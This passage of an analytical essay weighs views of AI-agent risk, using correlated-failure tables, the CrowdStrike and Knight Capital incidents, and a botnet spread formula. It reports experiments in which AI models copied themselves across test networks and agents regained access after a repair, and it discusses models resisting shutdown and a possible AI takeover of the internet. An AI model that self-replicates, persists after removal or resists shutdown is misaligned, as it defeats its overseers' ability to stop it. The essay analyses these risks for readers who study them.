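This is true whether each failure has its own cause or all of them share one, but the chance of a very bad year is very different in the two cases.

| Chance in any one year | Every failure has its own cause | A tenth of each firm's risk comes from a shared cause | All the risk comes from a shared cause |
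|---|---|---|---|
| No firm fails | 37% | 41% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more firms fail | About 1 in 9 million | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 1,000 firms fail | Effectively zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With separate causes, the chance that all the firms fail in the same year is 0.001 to the power of 1,000. With a single shared cause, it is 0.1%, or about 1% over ten years. The middle column is probably the most useful, because it shows that sharing only a tenth of the risk makes a year with ten or more failures about 900 times as likely as it would be with separate causes.

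A fully shared risk can also look very safe for a long time. There is a 99% chance that all 1,000 firms would get through a decade without a failure, and each could conclude from its own experience that its agent was dependable.

Simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread over many years. A hospital that loses its records can send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that hospital uses the same agent and lost its records at the same time. Specialists who could restore one company's systems in a day couldn't restore a thousand companies' systems that quickly.

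A shared cause might be a new version of a popular model that treats "archived" files as safe to delete. Every firm whose agent can delete files would be exposed as soon as it received the update. But firms give their agents different permissions, instructions and data, so the same flaw would rarely have the same effect everywhere. The right-hand column is therefore an upper limit. No published study appears to have measured how much of the risk firms share.

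Firms that use different models can still depend on the same cloud company or identity provider. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising only a few widely used software providers. An agent working inside such a provider could already have permissions that reach thousands of customers, so it might not need to compromise anything.

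Failures that occur in the same week don't necessarily share a cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations have linked the American outages of November 2026 to separate technical problems.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A fault at a shared supplier can crash its customers' computers, as has already happened with ordinary software. CrowdStrike sells security software that has some of the deepest permissions Windows allows. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers a faulty update meant to help the software recognise new threats. The update referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so it read memory past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

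Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

The customers had authorised CrowdStrike to send updates, so this was an authorised mistake, like a manager ordering an agent to delete the wrong table. Many customers had chosen to receive new versions of the program only after others had tried them. That setting didn't apply to this type of update, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike had an automatic check for faulty updates, but the check had a bug and let this one through.

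CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. The fault could not spread between computers, didn't affect Macs, and left customers' data intact. Technicians could usually fix a computer by deleting one file, though they often had to do this by hand on each machine. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the Windows computers running its software were back online by 25 July.

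The company has since released such updates in stages, starting with a small group of customers. The same precaution would limit the harm if an agent mistook a bad update for a good one, provided the agent couldn't skip the stages.

### The Knight Capital loss

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, nearly collapsed in 2012 because of a fault in its automated trading. A technician had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused an old setting, and on the eighth server that setting switched on a trading function Knight had abandoned years earlier. The old function kept sending orders because the check for completed orders no longer worked with it.

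In the 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August, Knight made about 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. In their first attempt at a repair, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old function to start there too.

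Knight's servers had permission to trade, but nobody had approved these trades. The company had no overall limit that would have halted the orders automatically, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

The rest of the market limited the damage. Other firms used different software and took the other side of Knight's trades, so the loss fell mainly on Knight. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. Investors put $400 million into Knight within days, and a rival later merged with it.

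Knight's loss makes Russell's broader point about financial markets plausible, at least for a single firm, although it did not involve stolen information. Software with valid permissions and no hostile aim can lose a fortune before its owners understand what is happening. A market-wide disaster would require a failure of the kind in the table's shared-cause column, in which many firms' agents make the same bad trades at once and few firms are left to trade against them.

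Hindustan Times cites reports that several American banks are restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop one that exceeds its authority. In June 2026, India's central bank proposed that financial firms be able to override or deactivate their models, including with a kill switch.

### Irreversible harm and fast spread

People could rebuild or replace whatever CrowdStrike's update and Knight's old function destroyed. The CrowdStrike outage would have been far worse if the update had also erased each computer's disk, because every customer would have depended on its backups at the same time. Physical harm can be worse still, because backups can't undo it.

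A failure that spreads from one system to another also gives responders less time. Suppose each hijacked device hijacks b more devices a day, and its owner takes t days to clean it. The average number of new devices that each one hijacks is

R = b × t.

If b is 0.5, the botnet shrinks when owners clean their devices within a day (R is 0.5) and grows when they take four days (R is 2). Even a botnet that spreads slowly can therefore grow if owners are slow to clean their devices, and many owners of cheap cameras and television boxes never notice that someone has hijacked them.

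Anthropic published experiments on this kind of spread in October 2026, a month after Amodei's essay. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that an agent could combine the computing power of cheap connected devices to run other AI models. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used in its investigation, could complete every step of copying itself across a simplified test network, as could stronger models.

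Smaller models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, completed many of the individual tasks but did not reliably complete the whole process. Anthropic projected that they could do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

These experiments partly answer an objection from Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He told Sabin that an AI botnet, unlike an ordinary one, needs models and computing power. A company that provides a commercial model can monitor its use and cut off access, while someone who runs an open model has to pay for the computers. But if a botnet runs its model on stolen devices, its operator doesn't have to pay for computers, and no provider can cut off access.

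Anthropic's evidence has other limits. The researchers had removed some security measures from the test network, and they didn't show that a model could copy itself through commercial data centres. Parts of the process could also take days on weak hardware. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks the scenario is worth considering but says nobody yet knows how likely it is.

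Misra doubts that anything could take over the whole internet. He told CBS News that it consists of separate networks with millions of routers from different manufacturers, so there is "no central switch to flip". This is a good argument against the most literal reading of Amodei's claim, but Vardi points out that a disaster wouldn't require taking over the whole internet. Misra's argument is less reassuring about a botnet that controls only badly secured devices and uses them to knock hospitals and banks offline.

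### What would count against each view

The CrowdStrike and Knight failures fit the ordinary-risk view well. Each caused enormous losses without an AI agent, and established controls such as staged updates and trading limits would have contained the damage. The view accounts less well for failures with a shared cause, because a firm can restrict its own agent's permissions but can't easily find out how many of its suppliers and competitors depend on the same model.

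A severe failure at an organisation with narrow permissions, working backups and safeguards that were independent of one another would count against this view. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence against it, because OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test and overlooked warnings. But people who hold the view would have to say beforehand which controls are enough, because someone can find a missing control after any disaster.

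The argument that agents pose a new kind of risk depends more on their ability to make choices than on their speed. Knight's old function also acted faster than staff could respond, but it could only repeat one mistake. An agent can look for another route when a computer blocks it, which CrowdStrike's update couldn't do. If agents are a new kind of risk, firms that give an agent the same permissions as an older automated script should see different and costlier failures from the agent. Similar losses from both over several years would suggest that agents are faster, more flexible software with the usual problems.

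Amodei's warning requires more conditions to hold at once than the other two views do. The agents would have to spread faster than defenders could remove them, obtain enough computing power, and keep going after their operator tried to stop them. OpenAI's agents regained access after a repair, but many stopped when the company's test runs ended. OpenAI could still stop those agents, though it was slow to realise that it needed to.

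Amodei claimed only that a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the internet by September 2027, so the absence of a takeover by then would not by itself prove him wrong. Researchers could get better evidence by releasing the most capable agents of that time into a large, isolated copy of an ordinary network, with normal security and human defenders. If the agents repeatedly failed to maintain a botnet, his timetable would look badly mistaken.

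Russell's scenario has no date, which makes it harder to test. It would become less plausible if models resisted shutdown less often as they became more capable, in experiments they didn't recognise as experiments.

Much of the other evidence would have to come from real incidents. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every emerging pattern. If ten firms each have a minor accident with the same model in the same week, each may record it as a mistake in its own setup.
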